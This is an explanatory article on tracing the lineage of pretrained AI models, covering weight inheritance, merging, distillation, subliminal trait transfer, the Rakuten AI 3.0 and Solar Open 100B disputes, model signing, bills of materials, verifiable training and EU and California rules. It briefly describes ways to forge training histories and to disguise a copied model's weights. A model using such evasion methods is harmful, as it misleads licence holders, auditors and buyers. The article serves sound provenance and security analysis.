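# Tracing where pretrained AI models come from: inherited weights, encoders and training data

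## What does it mean for one AI model to descend from another?

Most developers build on existing AI models. They copy a model's learned numbers and adjust them, train a new model on text that an older one wrote, or reuse a finished component such as an image encoder. A model's provenance is the record of the earlier models and training data behind it, the people and companies involved, and the changes each of them made. Its lineage is the part of that record that traces the chain of earlier models from which its own numbers came. Researchers talk about parents, children, siblings and family trees. These terms are useful but a bit misleading, since a model can have five parents, can acquire behaviors from a model with which it shares no numbers, and can be renamed by its owner at any time.

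### Weights and the ways to change them

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions. The weights are the learned numbers it multiplies by, and a mid-sized language model has about seven billion of them. Before training, a program sets the weights at random (random initialisation), and the network produces gibberish. In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through the network, have it predict each next word or word fragment, and repeatedly adjust the weights slightly to improve the predictions. If they started with random weights and copied nothing from an earlier model, they trained the model from scratch. A pretrained model that other people build on is called a base model.

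Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model's weights further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as medical questions with good answers. The result is a derivative, a model whose weights came from changing another model's weights. Descent is a usable idea because the change is small. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.99 or above between fine-tunes of one base, on a scale where 1 means that two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. In the same paper, a compressed copy of the open model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

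Repeated fine-tuning produces a family tree of models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines this tree formally. The root is a pretrained model that was not itself made by fine-tuning, and every other model has exactly one parent. The child's weights are θ_child = FT(θ_parent, D), the output of a fine-tuning run that started from the parent's weights and used the task data D. The definition assumes that no intermediate model is missing, which is a strong assumption in practice. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, using the parentage that uploaders had declared. IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations, though only two of its eighteen children had children of their own. Some other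 lines in the data run to nearly 40 generations.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Training an adapter takes less compute because the developer freezes the base weights and trains only a small add-on, ΔW. In the popular LoRA method, ΔW is the product of two thin matrices, so for a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights a developer might train 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The developer can then merge the adapter into the base weights by addition, W_merged = W_base + ΔW. The coding model in *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) goes through this repeatedly, with one adapter merged before the next stage of training begins. Once merged, an adapter no longer exists as a separate part that anyone could detach and inspect.

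Merging combines whole models, usually ones fine-tuned from the same base, because their weights have to line up position by position. A common recipe is W = B + Σ λᵢ(Wᵢ − B), which scales each fine-tune's changes to the shared base, Wᵢ − B, by λᵢ and adds them to B. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that this is a weighted sum of the parents and the base. A merged model has two or more parents, so a lineage that includes one is no longer a tree.

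Quantising and pruning change a model's weights without teaching it anything. Quantising stores each weight with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 where the original had 16, and pruning sets some weights to zero, often the smallest. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tried both on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, pruning up to 30% of the weights, and its coarse measure of a shared base stayed at or above 0.999.

Distillation differs from other kinds of descent in that a student model trains on the outputs or internal signals of a teacher model without inheriting its weights. The developer can train the student on text the teacher generated, or on the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next word, which provides much more information.

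*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) sorted Hugging Face downloads by how each model was made. Fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads, models with continued pretraining (more training on bulk text) for 16%, and quantised models for 4%. Models that had gone through two or more rounds of derivation accounted for 7%.

### An invented model in four steps

Suppose a laboratory trains a base model from scratch and publishes it as Heron. A firm that sells software to clinics then fine-tunes Heron on its own notes to make Heron-Clinic. The new model inherits almost everything from Heron, because its weights are Heron's with slight adjustments. Whatever pretraining put in those weights, such as grammar, chemistry, prejudices and possibly a planted flaw, remains unless the fine-tuning happened to remove it. Heron's training data therefore still affects Heron-Clinic, even though the firm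 has never seen that data.

The firm finds Heron-Clinic curt, so it merges it with a sibling, Heron-Chat, which a hobbyist had fine-tuned on dialogues written by a large commercial model. The merge averages the two models' weights: W = ½W_clinic + ½W_chat. Heron doesn't appear in that formula, but the merged weights are still mostly Heron's, because both parents' weights are close to Heron's. The merged model also gets half of each parent's adjustments. Heron-Chat's adjustments came from training on the commercial model's dialogues, so the merged model may have picked up some of the commercial model's style without inheriting any of its weights.

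Next the firm wants the model to read scans. It downloads an image encoder from a third group, which trained it separately on its own data. An encoder is a network that turns an image, sound or text into vectors (lists of numbers) that another network can use. To connect the encoder to the language model, the firm trains only a new projector, a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into the form the language model accepts. The product now contains two sets of inherited weights with separate histories, so research into Heron will not reveal anything about the encoder.

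Finally, the firm releases the result as Vesper. This step leaves every weight unchanged and removes only the earlier name, which a buyer could have used to start tracing the model's origins.

### Weights, teachers and data

Vesper's history includes three kinds of inheritance: copied weights, behaviour or representations learned from a teacher's outputs, and shared training data. A representation is the pattern of internal numbers a network uses to encode an input. The three kinds of inheritance often occur together, but each can occur alone.

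A quantised copy inherits its parent's weights, with no teacher model and no training of its own. It therefore carries the effects of its parent's training data, although nobody trained a second model on that data and whoever made the copy need not have had any of it.

Inheritance from a teacher alone sounds less plausible, and the best evidence for it is a strange one. In the experiment that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, a developer tells a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and has it continue sequences of numbers. A student that trains on those numbers, which never mention cats, sometimes starts to like cats. Early results suggested that teacher and student had to begin from the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small open models and found that they don't. Between OLMo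 models that differed in both initial weights and pretraining corpus, 37% of students ended up favouring the teacher's animal more than every control student did. (They also got the effect without adapters, which tells against the other paper's title.)

Transfer is still much stronger when the models share weights. In Pythia, another open family, 97% of students beat all the controls when teacher and student came from the same model, and the median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When initial weights and data order both differed, 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 points. These results come mostly from tiny models and concern preferences for animals, and the stronger cross-model results in Pythia often came after training long enough to damage the student's language. The experiment shows that the channel exists, but not how much a commercial distillation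 would transmit through it.

Two models from the same experiment can be related through shared training data alone. Tang and colleagues needed models trained on the same text in the same order from different random starting weights. A public set of models was advertised as meeting this requirement, but they found that its supposedly different starting weights were identical, so they had to retrain two models themselves. Before distillation began, those models shared only their training data with the original.

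Actual releases tend to combine these kinds of descent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is named partly after its DeepSeek teacher, but it started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and *Who Built This Model?* still matches its weights to that model. NVIDIA then trained it further and published the result as AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which one could reasonably say comes from Alibaba, DeepSeek or NVIDIA.

### What Cisco counts as descent

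Cisco published a Model Provenance Constitution in 2026 because reviewers kept reaching opposite verdicts on the same pair of models, and because it needed a standard for judging its own weight-comparison tool. Under its definition, two models share provenance only if a causal chain of weight derivation connects them. The chain can be any length, and each link can be training that starts from another model's weights, distillation from a teacher, a mechanical change such as quantising, pruning or merging, or an exact copy.

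Similar models are unrelated if no such chain connects them. Llama-2 and OpenLLaMA have the same architecture and the same tokenizer (which splits text into pieces), but their makers trained them separately from scratch, so Cisco treats them as unrelated. The same is true of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, even though they share a maker and a name. Sharing training data or a random seed doesn't make two models related either.

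This seems mostly right, because the word "relative" would be useless if it covered every model with a Llama-style architecture. But two of the boundaries look doubtful, and one of them is the seed. In Pythia, students that shared only their random starting weights with the teacher, and were trained on the data in a different order, beat all the controls in 47% of runs, against 16% for students with the same data order but different starting weights. The OLMo models showed no such advantage, so it would be rash to move the boundary on this evidence, but "unrelated" may be too strong a word for models that share only a seed.

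Distillation is the more serious problem. Cisco counts it as descent even though no weights pass from teacher to student. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the firm VAIL, adds that training on synthetic data alone, meaning text that another model generated, currently does not count. But one common way to distil a model is to train the student on text that the teacher generated. The training run that produced Heron-Chat might therefore be the same whether the hobbyist who made it was distilling the commercial model or using synthetic data. Because of this overlap, Cisco probably has to leave synthetic data among its open questions, where it currently lists it.

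The definition also leaves a gap at Vesper's third step, because Cisco's list of nine mechanisms doesn't include attaching a borrowed encoder. An unaltered encoder presumably counts as an exact copy, but then one product needs two lineages. Chang and colleagues had this problem with one model in their sample, an NVIDIA model that handles images, and classified it by the ancestry of its language part.

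*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) limits lineage to fine-tuning relationships. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web-standards body W3C, defines provenance much more broadly. It covers information about all the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing, if that information helps someone judge the thing's quality or trustworthiness. This is the ordinary sense of provenance, whereas Cisco uses the word for something close to lineage plus distillation. Chang and colleagues accept that the other parts of provenance matter and put them under separate headings: who released the model, where the data came from, which models generated training text or scored answers, who hosts and updates the system, and how it behaves.

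### Who wants to know

A security team that wants to know whether a flaw found in one model could also be in the model it runs needs to trace every component, including the encoder. It would rather investigate a false link than miss a real one. Cisco's rule is instead to call doubtful cases "independent", on the reasoning that a wrong accusation does immediate harm, while other checks will catch a missed link. That rule suits a lawyer better than someone tracing a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off.

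A licence holder wants to know whether somebody built on its weights and dropped its terms. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the agreement. Laufer and colleagues found that parent and child models had different licences in 14.98% of 320,065 recorded pairs, and that when Gemma's licence changed, it was most often to the permissive Apache-2.0 or MIT licence. A licence holder looking for breaches would start with changes like these, though a changed label doesn't prove a breach.

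Regulators ask more broadly whether the provider can account for what went into the model. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to the companies that build on them. That documentation covers training data, which Cisco's definition deliberately excludes. A full account of Vesper would include the clinic notes and the hobbyist's dialogues.

A state that wants to buy "home-grown" AI may have several different aims. If it fears that a foreign power could read its data or switch off the service, Chang and colleagues argue, the relevant facts are who hosts the system and who can update it. If it fears an inherited flaw, the weights and training history matter more. If it wants to support domestic industry, it may only need to check where the publisher is based. A ministry that relies on the publisher's address for every purpose could reject a foreign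 model that runs entirely on the ministry's own machines, out of reach of anyone abroad, and buy a domestic one whose weights originated in the same foreign laboratory.

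## What can records, signatures and training logs establish?

A security team, a licence holder and a ministry would all start with what the publisher wrote down. On Hugging Face, this is usually a model card with free-form text on what the model does and how its makers trained it, plus some structured tags. One tag, base_model, identifies the parent model and can also give the method used to adapt it, such as fine-tuning or quantising. Laufer and colleagues drew their family trees from declarations like these. But Bin Adil and Aamir point out that the tag is optional and nobody verifies it, so an uploader can leave it blank or enter the wrong parent.

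### Gaps in the public record

Researchers disagree about how much documentation is missing. Bin Adil and Aamir say that over 60% of models have no documented parentage, citing *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* by Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025). But Horwitz and colleagues use "over 60%" for models with no documentation of any sort, and elsewhere put the share without a model card at over 50%. They found that fewer than 30% of models name a parent, although some of the rest are base models with no parent to name. A few months later, Laufer and colleagues found model cards for 67.04% of models. The surveys cover different dates and may have treated nearly empty cards differently, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

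Model cards are often uninformative. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) covers more than 800,000 models, of which at least 36% had no card. A search of the remaining cards with a language model found no useful information about the pretrained model in about 35% of them. That left roughly 330,000 informative cards, but many named only the root of the family tree, not the immediate parent. Based on a manual check of 500 cards, the paper estimates that fewer than half of the 330,000 named the immediate parent, or about a fifth of all the models. If Vesper's card named only Heron, for instance, a buyer would learn nothing about the hobbyist's dialogues.

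Derived models also tend to have less documentation than their parents. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". Nearly all models in family trees have a card, but this may not hold for models outside them, because a model usually enters a tree only when somebody has declared its parent.

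When tags don't provide enough information, researchers often use model names. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) draws on 3.02 million recorded parent-child links but still identifies families of open language models partly by the names uploaders gave the models. That method would miss a renamed model like Vesper.

The file config.json is harder to leave out, because Hugging Face's most popular software library reads it before loading any weights. The library needs the number of layers, their width and the vocabulary size to build an empty network. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) used these files to fill gaps in the records of 317,133 language models. More than half of the licence and reuse-method entries were empty. The team trained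 classifiers on the repository's tags and the names of the settings in each file, but not the settings' values. This works because people who adapt models change their settings in regular ways. They tend to drop general text-generation settings such as "temperature" and add task-specific ones such as "problem_type".

The classifiers identified a model's architecture type with 97.7% accuracy and its task with 91.3%. Filling in missing reuse methods let the team trace 131,788 family chains, up from 31,795. These methods are predictions of how a child model was made from a parent already on record, so they can't reveal an undeclared parent. The share of licence patterns containing a conflict barely changed, from 34.8% to 36.8%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because classifiers trained on labelled models tend to reproduce those models' patterns.

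A configuration file can also contain the name of the parent model. Ajibode and colleagues print one from a chatbot called rockchatbot, and its first line includes the name of Microsoft's DialoGPT-small. Such a line can remain because nobody thought to delete it.

### Rakuten AI 3.0

In March 2026 a configuration file became the centre of a public dispute. The Japanese internet company Rakuten had announced Rakuten AI 3.0 in December 2025, calling it the country's largest high-performance AI model. GENIAC, a government programme that supports Japanese generative AI, had paid part of the training cost. Rakuten (2025) said it had developed the model by "leveraging the best models from the open source community" and adding its own bilingual data, engineering and research. When it released the weights on 17 March, Rakuten (2026) shortened the phrase to "the best from the open source community".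 Neither announcement named a base model, nor did the text of the model card.

Rakuten disclosed that it had built Rakuten AI 3.0 on other developers' models, but it did not name them. Mynavi News' *楽天、GENIACプロジェクトの一環として開発されたAIモデル「Rakuten AI 3.0」提供開始* (2026) reported on launch day that the company had based the model on ones from the open-source community.

Users traced Rakuten AI 3.0 to DeepSeek V3 within a day, according to World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼*, which relayed a report by the Chinese outlet Guancha. Some became suspicious when Rakuten's model, asked about the islands that Japan calls Senkaku and China calls Diaoyu, gave China's claim as well as Japan's. That is poor evidence, because a model from anywhere might mention both claims. Other users found DeepSeek V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, named in the configuration file. KOCPC's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful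 Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026) listed the model type as "deepseek_v3", with 61 layers and a width of 7,168.

Rakuten's December announcement already contained hints about the model's origin. It described a mixture-of-experts model, which divides parts of the network into many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word fragment. The model had three ordinary dense layers and sent each fragment through eight specialised experts and one shared expert. A Hugging Face configuration file for another model of the deepseek_v3 type has the same three numbers.

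A matching configuration establishes only that two models share a design, as the unrelated Llama-2 and OpenLLaMA do. In principle, Rakuten could have built an empty network to DeepSeek's design and trained it from scratch, but that is hard to reconcile with Rakuten's own account of building on the best available models. It is even harder to reconcile with World Journal's report that Rakuten's first upload lacked DeepSeek's MIT licence and that, after users complained, the company added a NOTICE file containing the line "Copyright (c) 2023 DeepSeek". A copyright notice can cover code alone, so this doesn't quite prove that Rakuten copied the weights, but together the evidence makes a strong case. Comparing the weights would be the direct test, and World Journal's account includes no such comparison.

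World Journal also reports the view that Rakuten technically broke no rules, since DeepSeek's licence allows commercial use and modification. This seems slightly too generous. The MIT licence's one condition is that copies keep the copyright and permission notice. If Rakuten copied material under that licence, its first upload didn't comply until it added the file.

KOCPC called the model a "rebrand", which goes beyond the evidence, because a matching configuration can't show how much Rakuten changed. By September, Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* stated without qualification that Rakuten had built on DeepSeek V3. The same article lists a model from the Japanese laboratory Abeja, also funded by GENIAC, that builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Abeja has been more open about what it builds on. One of its models, listed in Rakuten's December comparison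 table, is named ABEJA-Qwen2.5-32b-Japanese-v1.0.

### Hashes and signatures

All the evidence so far depends on what publishers chose to write or forgot to remove. Cryptography can make part of that record much more reliable. Google (2025) argues for it because nobody can tell from inspecting a model's weights whether an attacker has tampered with them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) also notes on its model-signing project page that the people who deploy a model are usually not the people who trained it.

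A signing tool first computes a hash of every file in the model's folder. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short number, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different number. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The tool then writes a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list of each file's path and hash, and the publisher signs it with a private key. In the format that OpenSSF specifies, this one signature can cover the weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets, and it is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

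To verify a model, a buyer runs the tool on the downloaded files. The tool recomputes each file's hash, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the manifest's signature using the publisher's public key. If an attacker has swapped a weight file, its hash will not match the manifest. If the attacker has also rewritten the manifest, the signature check will fail.

The buyer also needs to know whose key it is. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets a publisher log in with an existing account and receive a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that account. It also records the event in a public log. Anyone checking the model supplies the identity and login provider they expect, as the example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. Publishers can instead manage their own keys or certificates without Sigstore. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac,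 Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the model-signing software in April 2025. Version 1.1.1, released in October 2025, was still the latest in May 2026, and its package listing (Sigstore, *model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025) labels the software "alpha".

A valid signature establishes that whoever controlled a particular identity signed these exact files, and that nobody has changed them since. It can't show where the weights came from. Rakuten could have signed its first upload, which lacked DeepSeek's notice, and the signature would have been valid. The firm that renamed its model Vesper could do the same. R. Sharif notes in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (a proposal, not an adopted standard) that Sigstore signs model files at rest and doesn't cover the provenance of training data.

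If two weight files have the same hash, one is an exact copy of the other, or both are copies of a third. Even the lightest fine-tuning changes the hash completely, so measuring how similar two models are requires comparing the weights themselves.

A developer could also sign a statement that a training run started from a file with one hash, used certain data and produced a file with another hash. A later investigator could use the signature to link the statement to the developer, who would be answerable for it. But the signature wouldn't establish that the statement is true.

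### Bills of materials

A bill of materials collects such claims in a standard form that software can read. The idea comes from ordinary software, where a company that learns of a flaw in a library wants to find out quickly which of its products contain it. The two dominant formats are SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. SPDX added profiles for AI models and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024, and CycloneDX added a component type for machine-learning models in version 1.5 in 2023.

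Both formats can record a model's lineage. SPDX describes a system as a set of elements joined by typed relationships, including one that links a model to the data it was trained on. CycloneDX has a "pedigree" section where a supplier can list a component's ancestors. A full bill for Vesper would have entries for the merged language model, Heron-Clinic, Heron-Chat, Heron, the image encoder, the projector, the clinic notes and the hobbyist's dialogues. Each entry could include a version, supplier, licence and hash. The commercial model that wrote the dialogues should be listed too, although the hobbyist may never have recorded which version it was.

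The comparison with software breaks down at an important point. Ajibode and colleagues liken config.json to the manifests that ordinary software packages carry. A package manager reads the manifest to fetch the libraries that a program needs, and if the list is wrong the program usually fails. Software dependency lists are fairly accurate partly because people notice when they aren't. A fine-tuned model needs nothing from its parent once training ends. Its configuration has to describe its shape correctly, but the entry for its parent can be blank or false and the model will run just as well. (An unmerged adapter is an exception, because it doesn't work without its base.)

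Sharif notes that SPDX and CycloneDX document lineage as metadata without verifying it cryptographically. Signing the bill doesn't verify the lineage either, for the reason already given. A hash for the parent helps by identifying exactly which version of Heron the supplier claims to have used, but no calculation on two hashes can show that one model came from the other. Ajibode and colleagues would like tools that scan a model's files on upload and fill in the bill automatically. That would save work, and it would be sensible to mark the results as inferred so that buyers can distinguish a classifier's prediction from a developer's first-hand statement.

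### Checking the training itself

A developer accused of copying a model may be able to back up its denial with records of the training run. The South Korean company Upstage released its training logs when critics questioned where one of its models came from. An ordinary log, such as a graph of falling error, is easy to fabricate, so researchers have looked for records that an outsider could test.

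Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that developers save the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the order of the training data and the training settings. In the simplest version of training, each step is

W_{t+1} = W_t − η∇L(W_t, batch_t),

where W_t is the current weights, ∇L is the direction in which the error on the current batch of data rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. A verifier who has the checkpoint at step t and the next k batches can repeat those k steps and compare the result with the checkpoint at step t + k. If the distance between them is below some tolerance δ, the segment passes. Jia and colleagues had the verifier concentrate on the segments with the largest changes in the weights, since replaying everything would cost as much as the original run.

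Storing the checkpoints is manageable. A checkpoint of a seven-billion-weight model takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a thousand take 14 terabytes, plus the running averages that most training methods keep and that a replay also needs. Catching fakes by sampling is harder. If a developer faked 5% of a thousand segments, a verifier replaying fifty at random would catch at least one fake about 92% of the time. If the developer faked only one segment, the chance would be 5%. Someone hiding a copied base model may only need to lie about the starting point, so a verifier interested in lineage should always check the initial weights and the first segment, whatever else it samples.

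Attackers can also exploit the tolerance. The verifier needs it because two graphics chips can round the same calculation differently, and the tiny differences grow over many steps, so even an honest replay won't match exactly. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang et al., 2022) showed how to construct a false training history for an existing model with less computation than training it, by altering the data slightly so that the replayed steps produce the results the attacker wants. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2023) presented attacks that need even less computation and work across more settings of the verifier. It concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how deep networks train.

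*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a different approach, in which the developer commits in advance to a random seed, the number from which a program generates its "random" choices. The verifier can then regenerate the starting weights and the order of the data, which leaves the developer much less freedom to invent a training history afterwards. The method also relies on the fact that a model briefly overfits to data it has just seen. At each checkpoint, the model's error should be unusually low on the most recent batches, and this effect should fade as training continues. The verifier can measure this dip in error without replaying any training, and it will be missing for data that the developer claims to have used but didn't.

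In their experiments, these checks caught all the attacks then known from the proof-of-learning literature. But the checks seem better suited to exposing invented data than hidden data. If a developer adds a small amount of undisclosed text, the dips for the disclosed text still appear where they should. To find the extra text, the verifier would probably have to replay the segment that contains it.

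Without hardware noise, a verifier could set the tolerance to zero. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer compute at higher precision than necessary, round the results, and record the direction of rounding in close cases so that the verifier could round the same way. The researchers reproduced training exactly across three types of graphics chip, for an image model with 23 million weights and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Both models are far smaller than Rakuten's, which has 671 billion weights.

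Hardware attestation can provide evidence about a training run without replaying it. Some processors have a protected area that runs a program and signs a statement of which code ran and on what inputs, using a key the manufacturer built into the chip. In principle, such a chip could certify that a run began from random weights. A verifier then has to trust the chip instead of the developer, but the developer often has physical access to the chip. In October 2025, the TEE.fail paper demonstrated an attack that lets someone with such access extract signing keys from current Intel and AMD systems, using equipment that cost under $1,000.

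A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove mathematically that it carried out a specified computation, without trusted chips and without revealing anything about private inputs such as the training data. Abbaszadeh and colleagues did this for a network of about 10 million weights in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, but generating it took many minutes for each training step, and training a large language model takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

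Even a perfect proof of training could show only that a model started from random weights and saw exactly the listed text, not who or what wrote that text. A developer could distil another company's model, list every generated document accurately, and prove that no weights had been copied.

### What the law requires

Few developers have to prove anything about their training, but the law increasingly requires them to describe it. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to companies that build on the model and to keep a fuller technical file for the authorities, covering the training process and the type and origin of the data. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights, are exempt from the two documentation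 duties unless the model poses systemic risk, but they still have to publish the summary. The duties took effect for new models in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine providers followed a year later.

The summary is the most useful of these documents for tracing descent because anyone can read it. In its July 2025 template, the Commission asks a provider who modified an existing general-purpose model to name that model. It also asks about synthetic data and which models generated it. A provider who completes the form honestly would reveal any base model it copied and any teacher model, which is more than most model cards reveal.

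Many companies that build derivatives never have to fill in the form, though. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion word fragments. With 37 billion weights active for each fragment, and the usual estimate of six operations per weight, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A company would have to train the model on roughly five trillion more fragments to exceed the threshold. Rakuten's announcements give no figure for its own computing, but ordinary fine-tuning falls far short of this. The rule spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but it also lets a company rename a lightly modified model without any duty under Article 53 to name the original.

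From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of digital products to draw up a software bill of materials covering at least the top-level dependencies. A list of only those dependencies could include Vesper but omit Heron.

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post information about their training data since January 2026. It covers more downstream developers than the EU rules because it applies to anyone who substantially modifies a system, which can include fine-tuning. The developer must summarise the datasets, give their sources or owners, and disclose whether it used synthetic data. It doesn't have to name the base model or the model that generated the synthetic text. California's SB 53, which covers the largest models, counts the computing power used to train an earlier model as well as the power used to modify it when determining whether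 a developer is covered. A developer may therefore need to know which models its own was built from to work out its obligations, but it doesn't have to publish that information.

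## Can a comparison of weights show descent?

A company that lightly modifies a model may have no legal duty to name the original. But if it publishes the weights, anyone who has the original can compare the two. If the models have the same shape, the comparison usually gives a clear answer, and newer methods often work even when somebody has disguised the copy. Public disputes have gone wrong for simpler reasons, such as a badly chosen statistic or a missing baseline.

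### Why unrelated models have unrelated weights

A block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights starts out as random numbers, roughly half of them negative. Cosine similarity depends on the sum of the products of weights in matching positions. If two developers fill their blocks separately, the positive and negative products almost cancel, so the cosine similarity is typically within about 0.0005 of zero.

Training doesn't make the two models' weights similar, even if the models learn similar things. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each responding to some pattern in the input. Llama-2-7B, for example, has 11,008 in each of its 32 layers. The order of the units doesn't affect the output, so a developer can swap unit 3 with unit 7, along with the weights going into and out of them, without changing the model's behavior. Two training runs might both produce a unit that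 responds to French, but it could be unit 3 in one model and unit 9,000 in the other, depending on the random starting weights.

Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work and changes them in very small steps. Suppose a developer trains for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, which is roughly the most that a common training method moves any weight in one step. Then no weight can move much more than 0.02 in total. Because successive steps partly cancel, a typical weight might move only about 0.0006. If that weight starts at about 0.02, it changes by 3%, and the model would still score about 0.9996 against its parent. Bin Adil and Aamir measured 0.9998 between Llama-2-7B and Nous-Hermes, which was fine-tuned from it.

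### Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation

For two lists of numbers, a and b, the formula for cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each list's own average, ā or b̄:

r(a, b) = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / (√Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × √Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²).

Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation both run from −1 to 1, but they can give nearly opposite results for the same numbers. For example, if a = (0.5, 0.6, 0.7) and b = (0.7, 0.6, 0.5), the products of matching numbers add up to 1.06 and the squares of each list add up to 1.10, so the cosine is 1.06/1.10, or about 0.96. Subtracting the average, 0.6, from every number gives (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), which are opposites, so the Pearson correlation is −1. The cosine was high only because all six numbers are positive and of similar size.

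Most weight matrices have an average close to zero, so the two measures give nearly the same answer. But the choice matters a lot for some smaller sets of weights that are almost entirely positive. If two unrelated lists have positive averages, and each has a standard deviation c times its average, their expected cosine is 1/(1 + c²). When c is 0.1, the expected cosine is 0.99.

### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

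Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the startup Sionic AI, made this mistake on 1 January 2026 in claiming that Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage had built Solar Open 100B, which has about 100 billion weights, for a South Korean government project to develop independent foundation models. The accusation was serious because the project was due to eliminate one of its five teams that month. According to KoreaTechDesk, the science ministry required teams to start from random weights, and a model that reused any pretrained weights would not have qualified as built from scratch.

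Ko had compared the models' LayerNorm weights, the learned numbers that multiply each value passing between layers after a normalisation step rescales it. KoreaTechDesk reported the cosine similarity in his original claim as 96.8%, while Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* gives it as 0.99. In that second analysis, Sionic AI accepted that LayerNorm weights in many models stay mostly positive and close in value after training, which inflates the cosine similarity. It then compared other pairs of models and added the Pearson correlation.

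| Comparison | Relationship | Average cosine | Average Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air | disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | parent and derivative | about 1.0 | about 1.0 |
| Comparison with Microsoft's Phi | unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

An unrelated model therefore had a higher cosine than the supposed copy. The formula for unrelated lists shows how this could happen: a cosine of 0.95 needs weights that vary by about 23% around their average, and 0.99 needs only 10%. The Pearson column separates the real derivative from the other two without difficulty. For lists of a few thousand numbers, chance alone routinely produces correlations of 0.01 or 0.02. (Both measures came out close to 1 for an image encoder in a model from Naver, another team in the project.)

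These figures remove the evidence for Ko's claim, but they don't prove that Upstage trained the whole model from scratch. Someone who wanted to hide a copy could multiply each LayerNorm weight into the matrix that follows it and set the LayerNorm weight to 1. The model's outputs wouldn't change, but the LayerNorm comparison would be useless. Nobody seems to have accused Upstage of doing this, but the possibility means that comparing one small set of weights can't establish much.

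Upstage had better evidence in its training logs and checkpoints. Digital Today reported that Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed them on 2 January to about 70 people from industry and government, with about 2,000 more watching online. The logs showed a high initial error that fell over about three months of training. A network with random weights gives roughly equal probability to every entry in its vocabulary, so with Solar's 196,000 entries its error should start near ln(196,000), or about 12.2. A copy of GLM that kept GLM's vocabulary would start far lower. But a developer who copied the inner layers and attached a new, untrained vocabulary could also see a high initial error, at least briefly. The checkpoints are therefore more useful than the logs, because an auditor can compare an early checkpoint's weights directly with GLM's.

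Kim also made a weaker argument. He pointed out that the disputed weights were only about 0.0004% of the model and concluded that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. But Ko had compared only that 0.0004%, so the rest could in principle have been identical.

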